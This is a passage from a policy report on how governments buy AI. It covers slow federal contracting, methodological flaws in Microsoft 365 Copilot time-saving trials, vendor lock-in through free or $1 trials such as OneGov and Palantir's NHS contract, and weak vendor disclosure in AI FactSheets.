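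Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals, and that at this pace the government was no longer buying innovation. Two years is the upper end of one department's experience, not an average of the 44 contracts. But AI products change so fast that even one year would be a serious handicap.

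Agencies therefore look for ways around the rules. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. FEMA's officials could not meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one. That contract left little room for terms about AI, so they could not require the vendor to test after the purchase whether the tool still worked.

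Other shortcuts have similar drawbacks. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot the agency hadn't asked for. An agency that gets AI this way may have no contract terms covering it, which GAO warns raises the risk of unexpected costs and of a model that grows less reliable over time. The defence department can use special agreements that are exempt from most purchasing rules. These agreements attract companies that avoid ordinary government work, but GAO has found that using them can reduce accountability and transparency.

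Slow contracting rules exist for good reasons. MD Anderson avoided competition for most of its cancer project and later could not establish what its contractors owed it. A contract that takes two years may well be fairer and clearer than one that takes two months. But much of the delay officials described came from market research and waiting for approval, neither of which tests the product.

### Three retired tools and few records

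One of the Veterans Affairs purchases was SoKAT, a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking so that crisis staff could step in. The department considered products on an existing government contract but chose to pay a single vendor to develop one instead. It retired SoKAT in January 2023 without putting it into production, because officials concluded that it did not improve on what they already had enough to justify the extra cost.

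That was a reasonable way for a pilot to end, but nobody wrote down what the team had learned. The department has several other AI projects on suicide prevention, and their staff might have found it useful to know which warning signs the software missed, how often it raised a false alarm, and how large an improvement would have been worth paying for. GAO called the lack of a record a missed opportunity.

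FEMA has retired two tools that GAO examined, the one for disaster plans and another that used aerial photographs to assess damaged buildings. FEMA staff found that the second tool had trouble distinguishing types of home, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training pictures. They told the vendor but did not record these weaknesses for colleagues elsewhere who might use the same contract. They also could not share the results with state governments, because the agency had not secured the necessary data rights when it signed the contract.

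GAO found during its review that FEMA had recently chosen to keep the damage-assessment vendor for another 12 months. In February 2026, however, homeland security officials told the auditors that both tools had been retired. GAO gives no reason for either decision, so an agency considering a similar product cannot tell whether the tools performed badly, lost their funding or were replaced by something better.

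GAO found that the records were missing because none of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. The White House budget office had told agencies in April 2025 to share what they learned through a common online library, but officials at all four said they were not ready to do so. Staff at every agency GAO interviewed said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

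GAO recommended that each of the four agencies make collecting lessons compulsory and send the results to the library. All four agreed, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO's website lists all four recommendations as open, which means GAO has not yet confirmed that any agency has acted.

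## Why pilot results overstate the benefit at scale

An agency that records its pilot's results can still expect too much from them. Officials often multiply the gain they measured in the trial by the number of people who will eventually have the tool. This assumes that the gain was real and that everyone else will use the tool as the participants did.

The best-documented examples are the British and Australian governments' trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and searches the user's files. The two governments gave it to thousands of civil servants and described their methods in enough detail to show how they got their results.

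### What the Copilot trials measured

In the largest trial, 20,000 staff at 12 British government bodies had Copilot for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, based on a survey that 7,115 of them answered. People chose a range for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the replies. Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to 13 days over a working year, which Microsoft advertised as "almost 2 weeks per year". The Government Digital Service could not establish how people had spent the time.

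The Department for Business and Trade (2025), in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, asked holders of its 1,000 licences to keep a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. The analysts then corrected for work that Copilot had created. If someone did not use the output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the time they spent counted as a loss. The corrections cut the average saving from 2 hours to 0.6 for each data analysis task and from 1.7 hours to 0.4 for editing a document, but only from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting. The corrections may go too far, since a meeting summary that nobody would otherwise have written can still be useful.

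The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. But measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so it may have missed real gains.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2024) reported in *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* that participants estimated they saved up to an hour when summarising, searching or writing a first draft. Only a third used Copilot daily, and up to 7% said it added time to some activities. About 40% said they had moved time to higher-value work, such as planning.

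Unlike these three evaluations, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) measured time savings against a large group of staff without the tool. For a trial that ended in March 2025, the department asked staff with and without licences how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks. Licence holders reported 10 minutes less, or 19 minutes less after the analysts adjusted for job, grade, age, interest in AI and other characteristics. When the department asked licence holders directly how much time Copilot saved them, 63% said at least half an hour a day.

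| Trial | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 12 government bodies, October to December 2024 | 20,000 licences, 7,115 survey replies, no comparison group | Users' own estimates, in ranges | 26 minutes saved a day |
| UK business and trade department, October to December 2024 | 1,000 licences, about 70% for volunteers; 300 usable diaries | Diaries, corrected for unused and extra work, plus a few observed tasks | Between 1.3 hours saved and 0.6 hours lost per task, depending on the task |
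| Australia, 56 agencies, first half of 2024 | 5,765 licences for staff who put themselves forward; 831 replies to the final survey; no comparison group | Users' own estimates and opinions | Up to an hour saved on some tasks |
| UK work and pensions department, October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 licences, for volunteers and nominees; 1,716 users compared with 2,535 non-users | Staff's own reports of time spent on eight tasks | 10 minutes less, or 19 after adjustment |

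The Department for Work and Pensions' headline saving of 19 minutes seems to be an average per task rather than a daily total. The department also gives a saving for each of the eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information, and these average 19. Adding up the tasks would give more than two and a half hours a day, far more than most users claimed. It is much more likely that people can't report accurately how long they spend on email, or that the two groups differed in ways the adjustment missed, than that users saved this much time.

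### Volunteers and their estimates

People who volunteer for a trial are usually keener on the tool than their colleagues and often do work that suits it better. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations*, IT staff made up 5% of the Australian public service but 22% of those who answered the final survey. Service delivery staff made up a quarter of the public service but 4% of respondents. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions gave no Copilot licences to frontline staff, such as those in its Jobcentres, so its result cannot show what the tool would do for them.

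The Department for Business and Trade tried to avoid relying only on volunteers by giving about 30% of its Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff. It found that they were as satisfied as the volunteers. But only about 54 of the roughly 300 randomly chosen people returned a usable diary, about half the rate among volunteers. Staff with no interest in Copilot were probably less likely to return one.

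Self-reported savings are also unreliable because people have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and few of them have ever timed it. Some want to please whoever gave them the tool, or to keep it. By the end of the Department for Work and Pensions trial, 77% of users were extremely interested in having their licence extended, and the department acknowledged that this might have influenced their answers.

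The Department for Business and Trade checked the time savings staff had recorded in diaries by watching six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without. The Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with more than 41 for the others, and did it better. But in Excel they took about 25 minutes, compared with about 20 for the others, and made more mistakes, although the diaries had shown a saving on data analysis. With so few people, differences in skill could explain either result. An agency could use the same method to test its own staff's estimates cheaply.

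The Department for Business and Trade found from computer logs that licence holders used Copilot an average of 72 times over 63 working days, or just over once a day. If staff in the other government bodies used it about as often, each use would have had to save about 23 minutes to reach the reported average of 26 minutes a day. Copilot could save that much time on a long report but not on an email. The people who answered the cross-government survey were probably heavier users than those who did not, which would make the average too high for the whole group.

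### What would have happened anyway

Without a comparison group, officials may credit a tool with changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by a quiet month or new staff. Chatbots add a further complication because many people already use free ones at work. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* In the UK, 55% had used generative AI at work. In the seven EU countries surveyed, 65% had, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The researchers recruited people through an online survey site, whose members are probably keener on technology than most, so the true shares may be lower.

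For staff who already use a free chatbot, the benefit of a paid licence is only what it adds. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, just after its trial of the paid version. The trial did not compare the two versions, so the department would need to do that before deciding whether to buy more paid licences.

A comparison group also has to resemble the users. The Department for Work and Pensions gave out licences first come, first served, and its users had much more experience of AI than its non-users. Its estimate of the time saved stayed between 10 and 12 minutes when analysts adjusted for grade, age, job and health, but rose to 19 when they also adjusted for interest in AI. The department suggests that keen staff would have spent longer on these tasks without Copilot, perhaps because they enjoy refining their work. That may be right,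 but the department measured their interest only after they had used the tool, when a good experience could have raised it.

The pilot could have avoided the problem by drawing lots among the staff who wanted a licence. Microsoft did this in the strongest study of Copilot so far. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months, half of them with Copilot, and used software logs to measure what they did. Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without, or about 16 minutes a working day. Those who used Copilot regularly spent 3.6 fewer hours, a fall of 31%, and probably also finished documents faster. Time in meetings and the number of documents people wrote did not change.

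Most of the researchers worked for the company selling the product, but random assignment and the use of logs made it harder for anyone's hopes to affect the result. The firms were private and had volunteered as early adopters, so government offices might gain less. The estimated saving also depends on what is measured. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* counts only the time spent reading email and puts the saving for people given a licence at 12 minutes a week.

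### Extra help and novelty

Pilots often come with help that a routine service will not have. In the hypothetical pensions office, the vendor's engineers worked in two branches, but they could hardly work in all forty. In the British cross-government trial, much of the help came from the government. Departments trained and encouraged their staff, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) supplied materials. About 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month, which GDS wrote had taken substantial effort to achieve.

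Such help makes a pilot misleading only if the help ends with the pilot. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Committee of Public Accounts, thinks the British government should keep paying for training. He argues in City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens* that buying AI platforms will not by itself make civil servants more productive. If the government does keep paying, it should count the training as part of the tool's cost.

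People also try new things because they are new. Among the workers Dillon and colleagues followed, 55% used Copilot weekly at first, but only about 37% did in the last two months. The British trial lasted three months, and staff spent part of it on their Christmas holidays, so it was too short to show where use would settle. Novelty can also lower the measured benefit, because people are slow with a tool they don't know. Many British participants mentioned a learning curve, and some expected to save more time as they got used to Copilot.

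### Picking the best of many pilots

An agency that runs many pilots will want to expand the most successful one. Suppose ten tools each save exactly 10 minutes a day, but small samples give each pilot's measurement a random error with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The best of the ten results will average nearly 18 minutes, but an agency that expands that tool will save 10 minutes a day per person, even though its analysts did everything right. If each pilot were large enough to cut the standard deviation to 1 minute, the best result would average only about 11.5 minutes.

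The best evidence of this effect in government comes from trials of "nudges", small changes in how officials communicate, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid fine. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including all those run by two of the largest American units that test nudges for government. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

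The typical nudge in the published trials went to 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in government nudge units' trials. A small trial can detect only a large effect, and researchers rarely write up a trial that detected nothing. In a 2020 version of their study, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result were about a tenth as likely to be published as trials with one. In the final version, they attribute about 70% of the gap in measured effects to this selection. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since academics more often spoke to people face to face while governments sent letters and emails.

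*Scaling Nudges* (2025), which draws on 123 trials and two large experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, gives two more reasons why results vary. Nudges had less effect on people who were not very motivated to begin with, and less effect when researchers used a broader measure that captures people doing more of one thing and less of another.

None of these trials involved AI, so the six-to-one ratio between published and government results is not a basis for discounting a Copilot trial. The trials also don't show that a nudge weakens as a government spreads it, because the two groups of researchers tested different nudges. But small samples and selective publication of successes exaggerate the results of any kind of trial, and officials who learn about AI pilots from vendors' case studies see a similarly selected set. The findings on motivation and broad measures probably also apply to AI pilots,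 since volunteers are more motivated than their colleagues, and a clerk who saves ten minutes drafting a letter may spend five of them checking it.

A good result does not ensure that a government will adopt what it tested. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues followed up 73 nudge trials run by 30 American cities and found that the cities had gone on to use the tested message in 27% of cases. They adopted 30% of the nudges that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had no effect or backfired, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether the city already sent such a message mattered much more. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing letters or emails, compared with 12% of new messages. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities therefore got only about a third of the improvement they could have had.

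That pattern probably applies to AI too. An assistant inside a program that staff already use is like a reworded letter, while a separate tool with its own login, budget and support desk is like a new letter. If so, office assistants may spread easily whether or not they do much good, and a more useful separate tool may never get past its pilot.

### From a reported saving to a usable one

An agency can allow for several of these problems with a simple formula:

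Hours gained per employee = reported saving × share who keep using the tool × share of the saving that is real × share of freed time put to use

Over 220 working days, the British trial's reported saving of 26 minutes a day comes to about 95 hours. Suppose, using invented rates, that 40% of staff keep using the tool, half of the reported saving is real, and staff put half of the freed time to use. The gain is then 95 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 9.5 hours a year for each employee with a licence. If all three rates were 80%, it would be about 49 hours. Officials deciding whether to expand a pilot therefore need to know these rates at least as much as the reported saving.

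About 37% of the workers with licences in the Microsoft study were still using Copilot weekly at the end, compared with 64% in an average week at the Department for Business and Trade. It is harder to establish how much of a reported saving is real. In a 2024 study of 11 occupations, cited in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), Danish workers estimated that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their hours. The British figure of 26 minutes is nearly 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Both are users' own estimates, so even the lower one may be too high.

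The evidence conflicts most on what people do with the time they save. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who had saved time said they used it for other work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found, in a representative survey of South Korean workers, that generative AI reduced their working time by 3.8%. But the workers who saved the most time hardly increased their output more than the others did, and mostly took the time as leisure at work. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 79% of the public sector workers who used AI thought it had made them more productive, but only 29% said that more was now expected of them. Managers who don't know that their staff have spare time can't give them more work to fill it.

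The formula can understate the benefit. It multiplies averages, but the people who keep using a tool are probably those who save the most time with it. If the 40% who kept using it reported saving 40 minutes a day instead of 26, the gain in the example would be nearly 15 hours. The formula also leaves out benefits other than time. A clerk who gets a proper break may make fewer mistakes in the afternoon. Neurodivergent staff at the Department for Business and Trade were more satisfied with Copilot than other users, and one with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". Where benefits are uneven, buying licences for the staff who benefit most could make more sense than buying them for everyone or no one.

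### Early tools and unchanged offices

The small gains may reflect when and how the trials took place. Participants used the AI available between 2023 and early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Partway through the British trial, Microsoft introduced agents, which staff can set up for particular jobs using their organisation's own data, and the Government Digital Service left them out of its evaluation. The trials are therefore a poor guide to how much time a current system could save. But a new trial with the same design would overstate the benefit, because its volunteers would still be atypical and their estimates inaccurate.

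Reorganising work also takes time. In the Microsoft study, people changed what they could change alone, such as how they handled email, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues note that larger productivity gains often require an organisation to redesign its processes and shift responsibilities between people. If a clerk at the pensions office drafts a reply in one minute instead of ten but a supervisor still approves letters only on Fridays, the pensioner waits just as long. How much workers used Copilot also depended more on their firm than on the kind of work they had done before the trial. Workers in the least active firm used it in 6% of weeks, compared with 75% in the most active. Training or management might explain the difference, but the researchers could not observe either.

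This is a good reason not to treat the measured gains as a ceiling. It is a weaker reason to buy licences for everyone, because the larger gains would come from changes that no one in these trials made, and nobody has measured them. An office could test for such gains by changing how whole branches work. The pensions office could pick eight of its forty branches at random, give everyone there the tool and let supervisors approve letters daily. Another eight would adopt daily approval without the tool, to separate the two effects. The office could then use its own records to compare reply times and errors with those in the remaining branches. The trial would probably need to last a year and would cost more than a survey. The vendor might also update the tool halfway through, though a live service would face the same problem.

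## Free trials, later prices and the cost of switching vendor

The Copilot trials probably overstated how much time the tool would save. A trial can also understate what a tool will cost, because some vendors charge little or nothing until staff have come to rely on it. A switching cost is the expense and disruption of moving to another vendor. A buyer is locked in when its switching cost is so high that the vendor can raise its price or worsen its terms and still keep the customer.

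### From a free year to a captive customer

Suppose a ministry with 50,000 staff accepts a free year of an AI assistant. Staff learn which instructions get good results and save them. Over the following months, these instructions accumulate in the vendor's own format, along with uploaded documents and past conversations. Engineers connect the assistant to the ministry's email and case files, and each connection works only with that product. Security officials approve it for sensitive data, but a rival product would need its own approval. When the free year ends and the vendor sets a price, the ministry has no approved alternative.

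This can happen without bad faith, since a ministry would learn very little from a trial unless staff got used to the tool and connected it to other systems. But the ministry's bargaining position is strongest before the trial, when it has the least reason to think about renewal.

If the rival product is equally good and the ministry cares only about cost, it will stay as long as:

Extra annual price × remaining years < switching cost

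A ministry saves money by switching vendor only if the extra annual price its current vendor charges over a rival, multiplied by the years it expects to keep using such a tool, exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose switching would cost $12 million: $7.5 million of staff time (three hours each for 50,000 people at $50 an hour), $3 million to rebuild connections to other systems, and $1.5 million for new approvals and for running both products at once. If the ministry expects to use the tool for three more years, the current vendor can charge up to $4 million a year more than the rival, or $80 per person, before switching would save money.

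An official who has to justify the switch within a single budget year would accept three times as much, $240 per person. Governments that budget annually are therefore easier to overcharge than their size suggests.

The $80 premium is an upper limit, because the vendor can only guess at the ministry's switching cost and a rival may offer to pay part of it. A free year also offsets some of the premium. If the assistant normally costs $15 a month, the free year is worth $180 per person, while the full premium over three years is $240, so the ministry loses $60 per person. But the free year is worth $180 only if the ministry would have bought the tool at that price. The officials who accept the free year may also have moved on by the time the ministry pays the premium.

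### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In the summer of 2021, after foreign hackers broke into several US agencies, President Joe Biden asked the heads of large technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated what followed and interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who worked on the offer.

Many federal staff used a Microsoft licence called G3. The G5 licence adds advanced security tools and has a retail price nearly 60% higher, and Microsoft had struggled for years to sell it to agencies that already bought similar tools elsewhere. It then offered those tools free for up to a year, with consultants to install them. Agencies had used a single security tool less than Microsoft wanted during an earlier free trial, so this time the consultants worked inside the agencies and trained staff. Salespeople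 also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival products that the bundle made redundant. An agency that did so and later wanted to leave Microsoft would have to buy those products again.

The former salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military services, began paying for G5 when agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. One former sales leader said of the plan to turn free users into paying ones, "It was explicit that this was the end game".

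Most of these people spoke anonymously, and Karan Sondhi, who gave his name, now works for a competitor. Microsoft told ProPublica that agencies had been free to use other vendors and had kept the upgrades because they performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products but would not say which. Universal renewal is consistent with both Microsoft's account and its critics'. The department had resisted G5 for years because of its price, which suggests the free installation made the difference, but the hacks had also given it a new reason to want better security.

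It is also unclear whether the offer was legal. American rules generally bar gifts from contractors and require open competition. Microsoft provided the consultants under written agreements for donated services, and treated the software as a 100% discount on existing contracts. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the free software might break the ban on gifts, though he knew of no precedent for reading the ban that way.

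### AI assistants for a dollar or less

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the Microsoft offer with the deals that the General Services Administration (GSA) made with AI companies in 2025. Under a scheme called OneGov, GSA negotiates prices for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1. Similar offers followed for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

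| Assistant | Opening price | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | From 1 October, 50% off usage prices until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | Extended to the end of October, then 40% off usage prices |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | Extended twice, now to 28 February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | Offer runs to March 2027 |

FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools. GSA puts the savings from the deals at about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each employee with access. That estimate depends on what agencies would otherwise have paid, and many would probably have bought fewer licences or none.

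Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, had warned that the discounts would weaken agencies' bargaining power. She thought workers' habits would do more than technical barriers to keep agencies from switching, because "it's just such a pain to migrate". GSA denies that the deals create lock-in. Its official guide to the scheme, *OneGov IT*, says agencies can choose among products and must still follow the usual competition rules. GSA is right that the contracts leave agencies free to switch, but this doesn't address Tillipman's concern that staff would not want to.

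The renewal terms were milder than her warning implied. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved to charging for tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, with no minimum spend. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI also waived its monthly fee of $15 per user, which would cost a ministry of 50,000 people $9 million a year. Google put off the change by extending its existing deal, and declined to comment (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Competition probably helped to hold prices down, since several vendors already had products in agencies.

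The new prices have applied only since October, so it is too early to know what agencies will pay. GSA describes the ChatGPT price as stable, but a 50% discount keeps the price stable only if the list price doesn't change, and GSA's announcement mentions no cap on the list price.

### A department that could not leave in time

The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. With the $1 deal about to end, it gave notice in October 2026 that it planned to pay Anthropic for an interim service without open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department said it needed chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, and that only Claude could provide them because the requirement was to continue the existing Claude service. Any product already in use would meet a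 requirement defined that way. Tillipman said the notice described fairly general chatbot functions and amounted to an admission of dependence.

The department did plan to hold a competition later, with awards to several vendors. Cutting off a tool the whole department had used for ten months would also have disrupted its work, and might have led staff to use unapproved chatbots. But the timing was foreseeable, because standard federal contracts can take up to two years to award. An agency that accepts a one-year trial and wants a real choice of vendor at the end may need to start the competition before the trial begins.

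The Food and Drug Administration, another part of the same department, has shown that switching is possible. Its chatbot, Elsa, used Claude. Earlier in 2026, after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government, the agency began moving Elsa to Gemini. Staff could presumably keep using the same chatbot while the model changed. FedScoop does not report what the move cost or whether Elsa's answers got better or worse.

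### Palantir in the English health service

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, offered its Foundry software to the NHS for £1 in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic (Digital Health's *Palantir’s road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023)). The NHS used it to plan the supply of protective equipment and vaccines. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) found that the NHS then paid £250,000 a month for six months, and in December 2020 signed a two-year deal for £23.5 million. Few cheap trials grow this much. The Bureau also found that talks between the company and NHS leaders had begun well before the pandemic, so Palantir was already pursuing the NHS as a customer when it made the £1 offer.

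In November 2023 a consortium led by Palantir won the contract for the Federated Data Platform, which links data across hospitals and other NHS bodies. The contract was forecast to be worth £330 million over up to seven years, according to the official notice reproduced in UK Spending's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2024). The NHS pays for the service as it uses it.

The £1 offer helped Palantir get into the NHS, but it cannot by itself explain the 2023 award, because NHS England ran an open tender. Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023) names Oracle and IBM among the losing bidders.

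According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, many assessors scored the bids against set criteria and chose the consortium for its ability to meet the NHS's needs. In July 2025, a government body that reviews major projects gave the programme its top rating, green, which only 14% of such projects received. The rating means that the programme is on track, but it does not compare Foundry with what Oracle or IBM would have built. Marsden (2026), in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*, reports that MPs and doctors dispute the platform's value.

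The NHS's dependence on Foundry probably also helped Palantir win. By 2023 the NHS was using Foundry to run critical products for Covid-19 and for reducing waiting lists. NHS England's *Procurement* records that in June 2023 it signed a separate 12-month contract to keep those products going while it moved them to whichever supplier won. This was a sensible way to keep the competition open, but a rival would still have had to move every product in that time, while Palantir could keep running them. Without the bids and their scores, outsiders cannot tell whether that advantage decided the result.

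The evidence of dependence is stronger for 2026. The government could have used a break clause to end Palantir's NHS contract in February 2027. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an official review found that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive. In November a health minister, James Frith, told MPs that the contract would run until 2029 and that the government would start a new tender in late 2027 (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026).

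That timetable allows more than a year to choose a replacement and move to it. A break clause is of little use to a buyer that starts looking for an alternative a few months before the date. To use the 2027 break clause on the same schedule, the government would have had to start a tender by about the end of 2025, but it was still reviewing the contract in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*).

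Foxglove, a legal campaign group, disagrees that time had run out. According to EuropeanPowell's *One end date is not an exit* (2026), Foxglove claims the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after an early end. If so, the service would have kept going until almost the same date whether the NHS broke the contract in February 2027 or extended it. The NHS's bargaining position would have differed, though, because a supplier that has received notice cannot hope for another extension. EuropeanPowell also reports that Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs the extension was a certainty. A supplier might be that confident because its product is good or because its customer cannot leave in time.

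Spread evenly over seven years, £330 million is about £47 million a year. A rival that charged a fifth less would save the NHS about £19 million over the two extra years. If moving every hospital to a new platform cost more than that, staying was cheaper, and ministers could have decided to stay even if they didn't think especially well of Palantir.

### Making it cheaper to leave

The NHS contract contains most of the usual protections that reduce a buyer's switching cost. NHS England committed to only three years at first, can export its data at any time, and has terms for moving the service to another supplier. It owns the data model it commissioned and the products its own staff built. Patient records stay in hospitals' existing systems. These protections should make moving in 2029 easier, but they did not make it possible to move in four months. Palantir still owns Foundry, and software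 the NHS built for it may need rewriting to run elsewhere.

To make it easier to switch vendors later, an agency should settle before a free trial of an AI assistant that it will own the prompts (the written instructions that staff give the model), the uploaded documents and the records of past use, and that it can export them in ordinary file formats. GAO explains that the government's rights to what a contractor develops can depend on who paid for it, and in a free trial the government has paid nothing. Even with a complete export, a prompt that staff have refined for one model may work badly on another, so someone has to test the important ones again.

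An agency can put several models behind one interface, as GSA does with its USAi platform and the Food and Drug Administration could do with Elsa. This makes staff habits, as well as data, less of an obstacle to switching vendors, because staff keep the same screen when the model changes. But the agency has to build and maintain the interface, and it may lose features that set one vendor's product apart, such as Copilot's integration with Word.

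Charging by use makes it easier to try a rival, since an agency with no minimum spend can move a tenth of its work and compare. It also makes the bill harder to predict. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites a warning from the research firm Forrester that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. If 49,000 of the ministry's staff each used $5 worth a month and the other 1,000 each used $500 worth, those 1,000 would account for two thirds of the bill. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits, which control the cost but can also stop the people who get the most from the tool.

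Regulators have concentrated on cloud computing. The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, lets a customer leave a cloud provider with at most two months' notice and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that data-transfer fees and technical barriers made it harder to change cloud provider. It recommended investigations that could lead to special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Large buyers can sometimes negotiate the same protection, and several OneGov deals waive the fee for moving data out. These measures help most where an agency has huge amounts of data. In the example of the 50,000 staff, most of the $12 million was the time people would spend learning a new tool, and none was a transfer fee.

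The most useful protection may be a maximum renewal price, agreed in writing before the trial starts. Switching vendors would still cost as much, but the vendor would be less able to use that cost to raise its price. Vendors are most likely to agree to a maximum while they are still competing for the agency's business. The public terms of the first OneGov deals gave agencies little to plan with. A distributor's page for Gemini said only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price, without giving the price.

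### When some lock-in is worth it

An agency that avoided all dependence on vendors would give up some of what makes software useful. An assistant that can read a clerk's case files is harder to replace than one that can't, largely because it does more. A vendor that expects a customer to stay for years also has more reason to adapt its product to the customer's work and can charge less. The English hospital network found the chest-scan software easier to install because its trusts shared common systems, but it had accepted more dependence on those systems' suppliers.

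Microsoft told ProPublica that a single bundle closes the security gaps left by a mix of products and saves agencies from managing many contracts. US senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt have criticised the Defense Department for relying on one vendor, partly because they think using several would improve security. A flaw in a dominant product can expose many offices at once, and Chinese hackers have used Microsoft's security lapses to get into the email accounts of senior US officials. A small agency with two security staff might still be safer with one well-run supplier than with six it has no time to check.

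An agency's size also affects whether it is worth paying to make switching easier. Suppose the ministry of 50,000 spends $1 million a year keeping a second vendor approved, connected and in use in a few offices, and this halves its switching cost to $6 million. The most the main vendor can overcharge then falls from $80 to $40 per person a year, which protects the ministry from up to $2 million a year in extra charges. An agency with 5,000 staff and a switching cost of $1.2 million faces the same $80 ceiling, but halving its switching cost would save it at most $200,000 a year. Approvals and connections cost nearly as much for 5,000 people as for 50,000, so the smaller agency would do better to accept the lock-in or share a second vendor with other agencies.

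## How a government can check a vendor's claims about a frontier model

An agency that can afford to change vendors still has to find out whether another product would serve it better, and most of its information comes from the companies selling the products. Their claims are hardest to check for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

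### What vendors tell buyers

Since 2023 the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has asked vendors to complete an "AI FactSheet". Its 23 open-ended questions cover what a system does, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten officials.

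Two of the researchers scored the sheets from 1 to 3 on several topics. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. They scored poorly on testing. Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't tell from this what counted as accurate, or whether the questions were easy.

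A public dataset lets buyers compare products, but a city that issues building permits would learn more from testing a model on its own permit files. The lack of public datasets is therefore easier to excuse than a vendor's failure to report numbers or explain how it got them.

Vendors had several reasons to leave information off the sheets. The coalition puts completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. They also worry that competitors will use public-records laws to read what they send to a government. Many build their product on another company's model and do not know what data it was trained on. That explains the gaps on training data better than the gaps on testing, because vendors can measure their own product's errors without anyone's permission. Some had probably not tested their product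 properly, or had disliked the results.

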